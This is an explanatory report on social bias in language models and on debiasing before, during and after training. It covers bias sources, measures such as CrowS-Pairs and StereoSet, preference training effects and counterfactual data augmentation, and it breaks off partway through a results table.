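# Debiasing language models before, during and after training: what each stage corrects and why one stage is often not enough

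## What is bias in a language model, and what are the three stages of debiasing?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the words around them. Developers train these models on very large collections of text and use them to build chatbots, translation systems and screening tools for job applications. People wrote most of that text, so the models learn patterns about people as well as grammar and facts, and some of those patterns work against particular groups. Debiasing is the attempt to reduce these biases. Researchers usually group the methods by whether they act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model and its outputs. Many of these researchers think that acting at only one stage is not enough.

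### Social bias and the harm it does

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays social groups that disadvantages some of them. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) include in their definition that these differences arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. They also rightly call the term subjective and normative. A model that associates "sister" with women has learned the word's meaning, but one that associates "nurse" with women has learned a stereotype, and no formula can separate the two cases without a judgment about which associations are acceptable. The protected attribute is the characteristic on which unequal treatment is measured, such as gender, race, religion or age.

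The harm takes two broad forms. Harms of allocation affect who gets something, such as a job, a loan or a medical test. *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which An and colleagues had language models judge job applicants and varied the applicants' first names. The models accepted applicants with masculine White names significantly more often than those with masculine Hispanic names, though the rates also changed with the wording of the question.

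Representational harms concern how a group is portrayed in text, or whether it appears at all. For example, a model that associates "Muslim" with "terrorist" spreads a stereotype, and one that writes "both genders" leaves out non-binary people. Such associations don't immediately put anyone out of work, but they can influence later decisions.

Some harms are hard to classify as either portrayal or allocation. Language-identification software has labelled African-American English phrases such as "he woke af" as not English more often than their standard equivalents. Gallegos and colleagues count this uneven performance as a harm of portrayal, while Guo and colleagues stress that it often leads to a harm of allocation, since a hiring tool that misinterprets one group's writing will also evaluate it badly. However, showing that a method removes a stereotype from a model's sentences does not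 show that it affects who gets an interview.

### How developers make and use a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts a token from its context. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. Models of the GPT family predict the next token. Older models such as BERT, which much of the debiasing research used, fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence. Both kinds of model encode a word or passage at each layer as a vector of numbers, called its internal representation at that layer.

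Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to teach the model a narrow task, such as sorting CVs, or a general behaviour, such as following instructions. Bias in a pretrained model is worrying because many fine-tuned models can be built on it, and the bias may carry over into every application that uses them (bias transfer).

Most current chat models then go through preference training. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method. A further round may reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed an openly released model, Olmo-3-7B, through these steps. By the study's own measure, the proportion of bias was 35.8% after fine-tuning,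 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the round with checkable rewards. An account of debiasing that covers only pretraining and fine-tuning therefore leaves out steps that can considerably change a current model's measured bias.

After training, the parameters stay fixed while people use the model. A user or a company writes a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a decoding rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The company may filter the answer before anyone reads it. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias that can appear at this stage. Local bias is a difference in the likely next words, for example between those after "The man was known for" and those after "The woman was known for". Global bias is a property of a whole passage, such as a colder tone.

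### From loan tables to language models

The division into three stages is older than today's language models and comes from work on classifiers for tabular data. Each row describes a person, the columns hold facts such as income and age, and a label records a past decision. The classifier learns to predict the label, so if the past decisions were discriminatory, an accurate classifier will reproduce the discrimination.

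*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) sorted the remedies into data preprocessing, model regularization and model postprocessing. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for working data scientists, called the stages pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and matched them to the ordinary workflow steps of preparing the data, training, and evaluating the scores.

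Take a bank that wants a fairer loan classifier. It can change the table. A well-known technique, "massaging", ranks past applicants to find the ones nearest the line between yes and no, and flips some of their labels. The bank can instead change the training, typically by adding a penalty to the quantity that the training procedure minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (difference between groups)

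The number λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller difference between the groups. Alternatively, the bank can leave the trained classifier alone and move the approval threshold for one or both groups.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the current textbook account of each option's typical drawbacks. Correcting the data table before training works with any learning algorithm, but it can destroy legitimate, predictive patterns. Adding a penalty during training usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but it ties the method to a particular kind of model. Adjusting the outputs needs no retraining and suits systems already in service, though it can make the predictions worse.

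The three-stage scheme comes from research on reducing bias in machine learning classifiers, which was a small field for years. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found fewer than ten publications a year between 2009 and 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. Of the 341 publications they collected, 123 used methods applied before training (pre-processing), 212 during training (in-processing) and 56 after training (post-processing), with some counted in more than one category.

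Language model researchers adopted this scheme, but it fits their models less well. The bank has one table, one training run and one score per applicant, so it is clear what "before" and "after" training mean. A chat model goes through several rounds of training on several datasets. Its prompt is an input, like the training data, but arrives after training. And once the developer has finished the model, another company can fine-tune it.

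### Four stages, three stages, and labels that move

Gallegos and colleagues divide debiasing into four stages. Pre-processing changes the model's inputs, which they take to include both training data and prompts. In-training methods change the model's parameters through further training. Intra-processing methods change how a trained model behaves without further training, for instance by altering the decoding rule. Post-processing rewrites the output and needs no access to the model's internals. This matters in practice because customers who pay to use a model over the internet can often do little more than write prompts and edit answers.

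Guo and colleagues kept three stages and renamed them pre-model, intra-model and post-model. Intra-model debiasing, which happens during training, is easy to confuse with intra-processing, which happens after it.

The two surveys also classify some methods differently. The clearest example is projection, which is used by Sent-Debias and INLP. A researcher finds the direction in a model's vector space that separates, for example, "he" sentences from "she" sentences, and subtracts each vector's component along that direction. Gallegos and colleagues classify both techniques as pre-processing because the cleaned vectors can be the starting point for fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues classify them as post-model debiasing because they operate on a model that is already trained. Both classifications are valid, since the first is relative to fine-tuning and the second is relative to the original training.

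| What the method changes | Gallegos and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Convention used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, e.g. swapping "he" and "she" | pre-processing | pre-model | pre-processing |
| Training objective | in-training | intra-model | in-processing |
| Internal representations, by projection | pre-processing | post-model | post-processing |
| Wording of the prompt | pre-processing | post-model | post-processing |
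| Decoding rule | intra-processing | post-model | post-processing |
| Finished answer | post-processing | post-model | post-processing |

Other sources also disagree on how to classify debiasing methods. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) follows the four-stage scheme, with projection under pre-processing, but places chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning, under post-processing. The software package *FairLangProc* (2025) has pre-, in- and intra-processors and describes the last as "very similar to traditional post-processors". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses only two classes, training and post-processing. The discussion of the preprocessing stage in *Addressing Bias in Generative AI* (2025) includes a technique that masks biased weights at test time, without fine-tuning.

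Papers also classify Self-Debias differently. This method describes an unwanted kind of text to the model, such as text that discriminates by gender, and then lowers the probability of the words that the description makes more likely. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) calls it intra-processing. *Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls it post-processing, as Guo and colleagues in effect do.

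How methods are sorted into stages matters because people draw conclusions about whole stages. Gallegos and colleagues, for example, judge that pre-processing may have limited effectiveness. Their case is based partly on word swapping in training data, but also on prompts that failed to remove bias and on projection, whose effect on vectors may have little to do with behaviour on real tasks. Their judgement therefore covers more than data cleaning.

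This report classifies debiasing methods by what they change. Pre-processing changes the text or labels on which a model trains, whether in pretraining or fine-tuning. In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, and includes preference training for fair behaviour. Post-processing is applied after training and changes the model's internal representations, prompts, decoding or outputs, or makes small edits to its weights. Fine-tuning on a balanced dataset with an ordinary objective therefore counts as pre-processing, even though the model has already been pretrained. A single-stage fix uses one of these approaches, while combined debiasing uses two or three on the same system.

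### Measuring bias

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's vectors or word probabilities, apart from any task. Suppose a model completes "The surgeon said that ___ was late" with "he" at a probability of 0.60 and "she" at 0.20. The threefold difference is intrinsic bias, and so far it has cost nobody anything. Suppose an employer then fine-tunes the model to screen applications, and the resulting system passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with equivalent CVs. That ten-point gap is extrinsic bias, bias in behaviour on a task. It would be convenient if the first number predicted the second, but Gallegos and colleagues cite several studies that found only a weak or inconsistent relationship. (Some authors use the two words differently, for bias in the pretrained model and bias that arises in fine-tuning.)

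The most common intrinsic measure is the stereotype score. It uses a test set called CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "People who live in trailers are all alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped version as more likely, so 124 out of 200 pairs gives a score of 62. A score of 50 is neutral. A score of 38 is as far from neutral as 62 is, but in the opposite direction, so Liang and colleagues report the distance from 50, which is 12 in both cases.

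A model can reach 50 by falling apart. If a debiasing method damaged it so badly that it rated sentences at random, its stereotype score would look perfect. A second test set, StereoSet, guards against this by adding a meaningless option to each stereotyped and anti-stereotyped one. The language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful option above the meaningless one: 180 out of 200 gives 90, and 100 is ideal. The makers of StereoSet also combine the two scores into one:

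iCAT = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 62 gets a combined score of 90 × 38 / 50 = 68.4. If a fix lowers the stereotype score to 52 but also lowers the language modelling score to 70, the combined score becomes 70 × 48 / 50 = 67.2. The fix made the model slightly worse by this measure, but it could look like a large success in a paper that reported only the stereotype score.

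When a model makes decisions, bias is usually measured as a gap between groups in some rate, such as the true positive rate, which is the share of people deserving a yes who get one. If a system approves 80 of 100 men who would repay a loan and 65 of 100 women who would, the gap is 15 percentage points. Gallegos and colleagues state the general requirement that the difference between any two groups must not exceed some small number ε, which someone has to choose. Equalized odds is stricter because it requires equal false positive rates (the share of people deserving a no who get a yes) as well as equal true positive rates.

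### What "one stage is not enough" could mean

Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) argued in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that bias enters through annotation, training data, input representations, model architecture and research design, so measures against only one of these "will likely not suffice". They made the argument in a couple of sentences and ran no experiment to test it. Three years later, Liang and colleagues wrote that addressing bias at a single stage "is often inadequate", citing only Ramesh and colleagues for this claim.

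*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends starting debiasing with the pretraining data where possible, continuing it at every fine-tuning and at deployment, and adding guardrails on the output. Guo and colleagues say that combining all three stages will likely give the most robust results, because cleaning the data cannot correct bias that the architecture or training adds, and late corrections treat symptoms rather than causes.

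This argument is incomplete, because where bias enters doesn't determine where it can be removed. A check on the final answer could in principle catch bias from the data, the labels and the training. Ramesh and colleagues also list research design as a source of bias, and none of the three stages corrects it, so even correcting at all three might not be enough. The slogan combines at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

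One reason that debiasing at a single stage is often not enough is that bias can enter a model at several points. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) names four: the labels, the choice of samples, the representation of the data, and the fitting procedure, which can exaggerate a pattern already in the data. This reason is not sufficient on its own to show that one stage is often not enough.

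Another reason one stage is often not enough is that later training may bring the bias back, even if an early fix worked at first. A developer who cleans the pretraining data still has fine-tuning and preference training ahead, and anyone who downloads the model may train it again. Measuring bias in the same model before and after the next stage shows whether the fix lasted.

A separate worry is that fixes hide bias or move it. Bias is hidden when the measured score improves but the bias persists in a form the score misses. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Gonen and Goldberg suggesting that some debiasing merely encodes the bias in the vectors in a new way. Bias moves through spillover, when a fix aimed at one group changes the bias against another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten finished models and found that a correction aimed at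 one of gender, profession, religion or race often changed the scores on the others. Spillover is a serious problem, but it is at least as much an argument against narrow targets as against single stages, because three stages of correction all aimed at gender might spill over just as badly.

The last claim is that combinations do better. To support it, a combination has to beat the best of its own parts, not just the untreated model, without a larger loss of language ability. It also has to include more than one correction. Liang and colleagues count three stages in their system: text with swapped group terms, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains only a small set of parameters) on that text, and Self-Debias. But swapped text has no effect on a model until the model is trained on it, so the first two stages could as easily count as one correction and the means of applying it.

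## Where does bias enter a language model?

Whether one correction can be enough depends partly on where the bias comes from. Much of the evidence supports the common view that it comes from the training data. But the data can have several different problems, and the choices developers make after collecting the text can also introduce bias.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, object to the phrase "biased data" because it lumps together problems that need different remedies. They imagine two colleagues, one of whom builds a heart-attack detector from hospital records and finds that it misses more cases in women. The records had too few examples of women, so the detector improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains it. The other colleague builds a tool that predicts which job applicants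 are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier CVs. The tool scores women lower, and adding more women's records changes nothing because the ratings in those records are also unfair to women.

Their framework lists seven sources of harm. An earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, listed six, leaving out learning bias. Most of their examples concern loans, faces and criminal justice, but each source has a counterpart in language models.

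| Source | What goes wrong | Language-model example | Stage that acts on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The text accurately records an unequal world | A model links "nurse" with women because most nurses in the text are women | Pre-processing, by deliberate over- or undersampling |
| Representation | Group coverage is too low | A model answers badly about a region that few documents describe | Pre-processing |
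| Measurement | A label is a poor stand-in for the thing it should measure | Annotators mark harmless dialect as offensive | Pre-processing, by relabelling |
| Aggregation | One model treats different groups' language as if it worked the same way | A toxicity filter misreads local slang as a threat | In-processing or pre-processing |
| Learning | The objective or another modelling choice widens a gap | A compressed model loses rare dialect words first | In-processing |
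| Evaluation | The test does not resemble the people who will use the model | An English test clears a model for use in Hindi | None: the test has to change |
| Deployment | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | A recruiter ranks applicants by the warmth of a chatbot's summaries | None fully, though post-processing can change what the user sees |

Suresh and Guttag deliberately give no checklist of remedies, so the last column maps their discussion onto the three stages. The column also understates what later stages can do. For example, an employer with unfair CV ratings could narrow the gap in interviews by adjusting the pass mark, without correcting any of the ratings.

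Researchers on hate-speech detection have addressed the same source of bias at more than one stage. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection*, Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke (2025) sorted published methods by the source of bias they addressed. For measurement bias, they found attempts to remove doubtful labels as well as adversarial training, in which the classifier learns to prevent a second model from predicting the protected attribute. Their table lists seven kinds of method for representation bias but only one each for evaluation and deployment bias, the two sources that the three stages correct least well. They ran no experiments to test which methods worked, so the table shows only what has been tried.

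### The text, and the people who select and label it

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) cites earlier findings that Wikipedia, a common source of training text, has disproportionately many articles about men and about white people, and that its profiles focus on careers for men and on family for women. A model that learned perfectly from these articles would therefore be more gender-biased than the world they describe.

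Books add a skew in whose writing a model learns from. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) examined a collection of books arranged by decade. The collection's overlap with Books3, a set of about 200,000 books that developers have used for training, rises from 59% for the 1950s to 92% for the 2000s. Male, white, heterosexual and Christian authors predominate in the collection, though the gender gap has narrowed in recent decades.

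Before training, developers often run a quality filter, a small classifier that scores each document they have collected, and keep only the highest-scoring share. Such a filter could easily favour one group's way of writing, but its measured effect on stereotypes is inconsistent. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Keeping the top 10% of documents raised the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs by 3.70 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another. On StereoSet, the score rose for both, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

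Mixing two collections of training text gave no clearer pattern. A model trained only on the first scored 60.97 on StereoSet and one trained only on the second scored 61.92, but a model trained on a mixture with three quarters of its text from the second scored 63.49.

Some of these changes may be noise. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models trained on identical data but with different random seeds, which set such things as the starting parameters. The models' final CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points, slightly more than the largest filter effect, and their scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44. This is only a rough check because the models in the two comparisons differ in size, but it suggests that a three-point change may not come from the data when only one model is trained per dataset. Filters against toxic text can also remove harmless writing by or about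 minority groups.

Fine-tuning often adds human labels. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which hate-speech detectors flagged African-American English as offensive more often than standard English. If the labels contain that error, having the same people label more posts will repeat it, as with the CV ratings. Better-informed annotators can help. Suresh and Guttag describe a project by Patton and colleagues on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, which hired people from the community who knew what particular emojis and hashtags meant locally to interpret the posts. A general-purpose tool would miss those meanings and could mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression.

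### How word counts become geometry

Nobody writes a stereotype into a language model as a rule. The model acquires it from which words appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how far two words, a and b, occur together more often than chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in 1% of passages and "she" in 20%. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in 0.2% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.6%, three times the chance rate, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 3, or about 1.1. Training a model to predict words from their neighbours tends to make the vectors of such pairs point in similar directions, because each word then helps to predict the other.

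The classic demonstration used word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the word-embedding association test. It takes two sets of target words, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career words and family words. For each name w it computes

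s(w) = average similarity of w to the career words − average similarity of w to the family words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The effect size is the difference between the average s for men's names and the average s for women's names, divided by the standard deviation of s over all names. If men's names average 0.10, women's names average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the effect size is 1.6, which is very large. Embeddings trained on web text reproduced associations that psychologists had measured in people, including men with careers and women with family.

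The test is now mostly of historical interest, because current models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence. Bias is still linked to co-occurrence, however. For each test item, Yahia and colleagues measured how much more strongly the group term co-occurred with the stereotyped word than with its opposite (for example, "Italy" with "lazy" and with "diligent") in samples of the model's pretraining text. They compared this difference with the model's preference between the item's two sentences. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but one appeared by training step 2,000 and lasted, even after controls for word frequency and sentence length.

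Stereotypes also appeared early in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Its bias scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, while it was acquiring basic language ability, and then stayed fairly level. This evidence is correlational, since nobody removed the co-occurrences and retrained the model. But the timing is consistent with the model learning stereotypes from co-occurrence counts, and it is hard to see how a model could learn from such counts that nurses work in hospitals without also learning that the nurses in its text are mostly women.

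### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Suppose 80% of the nurses in a corpus are women. A model that learned this perfectly would give "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2 after "The nurse said that" (ignoring other words). If the decoding rule always picks the more likely word, every nurse in the model's stories will be a woman.

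Many systems instead pick words at random according to their probabilities, after sharpening them with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "she" from 80% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, although the model learned nothing false. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would leave "she" at 80%, which is still the skew of the corpus.

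A language model can change the bias in its training text without simply exaggerating it. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the text collection Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. The base model's proportions of men and women in different occupations closely followed those in the text, but women's share was lower in every occupation. Simple exaggeration would have raised their share in jobs that the text already associates with women. The decoding strategy doesn't explain the result either, since changing it hardly affected the base model's skew. The cause must be something the model learned, but comparing the training text with the output can't identify it.

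### Tracing stereotypes to parts of the network

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of gender bias inside GPT-2, an early model of the GPT family. They changed a word in the prompt, such as "nurse" to "man", and measured how much of the resulting change in the next pronoun passed through each neuron or attention head (a component that moves information between words). The effect was concentrated in a small part of the network.

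Yahia and colleagues used a related method on four families of small models. They first ran the model normally on a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart and recorded its preference between them. They then added random noise to the vectors for the group term, which disrupted the preference. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original values at one layer and one word position. The share of the preference that returns is

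recovered share = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

If the normal preference is 0.10, the noisy one 0.02 and the restored one 0.08, the recovered share is 0.75, so the information at that position accounts for much of the stereotype.

In the three families that had both a base and a chat version, the recovered shares followed nearly the same pattern across layers before and after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). Copying values from the base model into the chat model, or the reverse, also recovered a similar share. Post-training evidently left the original encoding in place. The strength of the stereotypes changed modestly, and the direction varied by family. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

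These studies help people who want to edit a stereotype out of a finished model, as BiasEdit does, but they don't show that the architecture causes bias. A model has to store anything it learns from text somewhere, so knowing where a bias is stored is little help in working out where it came from. A proper test would compare different architectures trained on the same text. Yahia and colleagues varied the data and the random seed, but the models they traced are all transformers, the design behind nearly every current language model. Ramesh and colleagues list architecture among the places where bias enters, but the evidence for it as a separate cause is the weakest of any on their list.

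### Tokenisers and compression

Technical choices outside the network, such as the tokeniser, have clearer effects. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent sequences of characters into single tokens, so words that are rare in the text used to build the tokeniser break into fragments. Guo and colleagues cite work by Petrov and colleagues and by Ahia and colleagues, which found that the same content can need far more tokens in one language than in another. A service that charges by the token will therefore charge speakers of that language more for the same request. Guo and colleagues also cite Ovalle and colleagues, who found that byte-pair encoding contributes significantly to misgendering. Low group coverage still causes much of this, but developers choose the tokeniser before pretraining, and neither a fairer objective nor a better prompt changes how it splits a name.

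Developers also shrink models to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with less precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested quantised models on 13 benchmarks in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. Quantisation could reduce toxic output and had no significant effect on sentiment, but it tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, especially under heavy compression.

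Suresh and Guttag cite Hooker and colleagues, who found that pruning, which deletes parameters, can widen performance gaps on underrepresented attributes, because a model with little capacity keeps the most common features. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so any skew in the larger model's answers becomes part of the small model's training data.

The slight changes that Marcuzzi and colleagues measured would probably not undo a strong correction. But compression is often the last step, and a company that tests the full model and then releases the 4-bit version has not tested the model its customers use.

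### What preference training adds

Preference training adds new human or machine judgements, comparing whole answers. Some developers train a reward model on these comparisons and use its scores to train the chat model, while others use DPO, which trains the chat model on the comparisons directly. Both methods use ratings as a proxy for quality, so both are open to measurement bias. If raters tend to prefer stories in which the engineer is a man, training will make such stories more likely, and collecting more comparisons from the same raters won't correct this.

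In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B write stories at each of its released training stages about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. A separate classifier judged which gender each story assumed. The odds that a story assumed a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises a 50% chance of a woman to about 76%, and a 5% chance to about 14%. The rise over the base model is secure, but the further rise at each later stage is not, because the statistical uncertainty around the three figures overlaps heavily.

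The fine-tuning data doesn't explain the shift towards women. Female words outnumbered male words by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. The shift also didn't remove the stereotypes, since the final model still described secretaries as women far more often than it did carpenters. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the share of workers it described as women was higher than in US labour statistics.

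Gadhia and colleagues don't treat those statistics as a target, and it isn't obvious who is worse off if a fictional scientist is a woman. A less visible change, in how much the stories vary, may matter more. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women varied more in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little or no measurable effect on the variety of those about women, so the stories about men ended up more varied.

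*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a preference for harmless options, which is not a social bias, but its results help to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. In one version of OLMo, the preference stayed flat through fine-tuning and then jumped at DPO. It never appeared in a sister model that went through the same training sequence. The first model's preference data consisted of rankings of chat answers, while the sister model's consisted of rankings of reasoning quality. This suggests that the choice of what to rank matters more than the DPO procedure itself. The same could well be true of social bias, but the study didn't test that.

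*Deep and shallow biases in language models* found that bias in Olmo-3-7B rose after fine-tuning, but the rise concerns arbitrary choices, such as naming the monarch almost every time someone asks for a random butterfly. Almost all of it came from choices that changed when the researchers reworded the question. Preferences that stayed the same after rewording were mostly present after pretraining, rising from 9.8% of cases at that point to 12.6% at the end of training. By analogy, this suggests that pretraining sets the durable associations and later training adds habits that depend more on wording.

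Social bias may follow a similar pattern, which would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers stereotyped sentences to their opposites and found that this preference barely changed after pretraining. Gadhia and colleagues measured how often women appear in a model's stories and found a large shift. If post-training raises the odds that a character is a woman in every job, the order of the jobs from most male to most female stays the same. A test that compares stereotyped sentences could miss most of such a shift.

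Yahia and colleagues showed that stereotypes persist through ordinary post-training. They conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They didn't test post-training designed to remove these stereotypes, and their own changes to the pretraining data had inconsistent effects.

### The same model in different hands

A finished model can be biased on one prompt and fairly neutral on another. In French, writers often use masculine nouns as supposedly neutral terms for mixed groups or people of unknown gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, gave six models general requests in French, some containing such nouns and some not. About 28% of the answers used masculine forms this way when the request had none, and about 79% did when it had some. Part of the increase presumably comes from models copying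 the user's style, which the user may want. Copying can't explain the 28%, and the models rarely used gender-fair forms unprompted.

The bias a model shows also depends on the task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared models' answers with a survey of 695 people in several countries about which roles they associate with men and women. When asked directly, the models gave answers close to the national patterns. When they wrote media content in local languages, the ratio of men to women was close to the one researchers have found in film and television, about three to one, a skew that an audit using only direct questions would have missed.

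In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence, and collected 300,000 responses. Overall, the models preferred white, popular, older and less stereotypically male names, but the preference depended heavily on the sentence around the blank.

People then decide what to do with the output. Suresh and Guttag describe tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Courts have used such predictions to help set the length of sentences, though nobody designed the tools for that purpose. No change to a model's text, training or output can guarantee that people will use it as intended.

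### When several sources defeat a single fix

When bias has several sources, a single correction is inadequate only if some of the bias arises after the correction or takes a form that it doesn't address. Suppose a developer balances the pretraining text so that half the base model's fictional doctors are women. If post-training then has the effect that Gadhia and colleagues measured, the share will rise to about three quarters despite the balanced text. A check on the finished stories could correct that shift because it comes afterward. But such a check examines one story at a time, so it could easily miss that the stories about women had become more alike, a pattern that shows only across many stories.

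## What can changing the training data correct?

Developers can try to reduce bias in training text by swapping the words that mark social groups, changing how much each passage counts in training, or deleting passages. Each method can change the text a great deal, but it is less certain that the model changes as much. The effect seems to depend on whether the model is trained on the altered text from the start or only during fine-tuning.

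### Swapping group terms

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) starts with a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". A program copies every sentence that contains a listed word, replaces each listed word in the copy with its partner and adds the copy to the training text. Some words have more than one possible partner, so the program first has to work out their grammatical role. For example, "her" becomes "his" in "her car" but "him" in "I saw her".

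Suppose a small corpus has 300 sentences, each about one engineer or one nurse and each containing one pronoun. These are the counts before and after several kinds of swapping:

| Training text | Engineer, "he" | Engineer, "she" | Nurse, "he" | Nurse, "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 300 |
| Originals plus swapped copies | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Swapped copies only | 40 | 160 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
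| Each sentence swapped with a 50% chance (average result) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| "He" changed to "she" until the totals match (average result) | 141 | 59 | 9 | 91 | 300 |

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) call the method in the second row two-sided CDA. It completely removes the link between pronoun and job, since the pointwise mutual information of "nurse" and "she" falls to zero, but it doubles the corpus. One-sided CDA, in the third row, keeps only the swapped sentences. This reverses the original skew, so it makes sense mainly for fine-tuning a model that has already learned from the original text. Counterfactual data substitution, in the fourth row, replaces randomly chosen sentences with their swapped versions and reaches the same balance as two-sided CDA without adding text.

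The equal pronoun counts in the last row are misleading. "He" and "she" now appear 150 times each, but engineers are still mostly men, and the share of nurses who are women has risen slightly, from 90% to 91%.

### Swaps that produce nonsense

If one of the nurse sentences is "The nurse said she was pregnant", the swapped copy is "The nurse said he was pregnant". This adds one to the count of male nurses, but it also teaches the model an odd association between "he" and pregnancy. "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911" becomes false if "her" changes to "his". The counts in the table would look just as good even if the data contained hundreds of such sentences.

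*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany and several partners, describes a pipeline with four components. The first uses a language model to draft lists of words for each group, which a person then checks. The second counts those words to measure how evenly the text covers the groups. The third finds and removes strongly worded stereotypes, and the fourth swaps group terms. The Fraunhofer team ran the pipeline on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia.

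The measure of group coverage is

imbalance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |the group's share of mentions − an equal share|

Small Heap has 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, or 71.6% and 28.4%. Each share is about 0.216 from one half, so the imbalance is ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. The highest possible imbalance with two groups is 0.5.

The team compared two ways of swapping. The plain version gives each eligible sentence a 50% chance of a swap from the larger group to a smaller one. The checked version skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president" or "war". In the remaining sentences, a language model usually chooses the replacement word, and a language model checks the result for grammar and truth. One person then judged 100 sentences for each combination of method and attribute, and leaving a sentence unchanged could count as correct.

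| Attribute | Imbalance in original | After plain swapping | After checked swapping | Correct decisions, plain | Correct decisions, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

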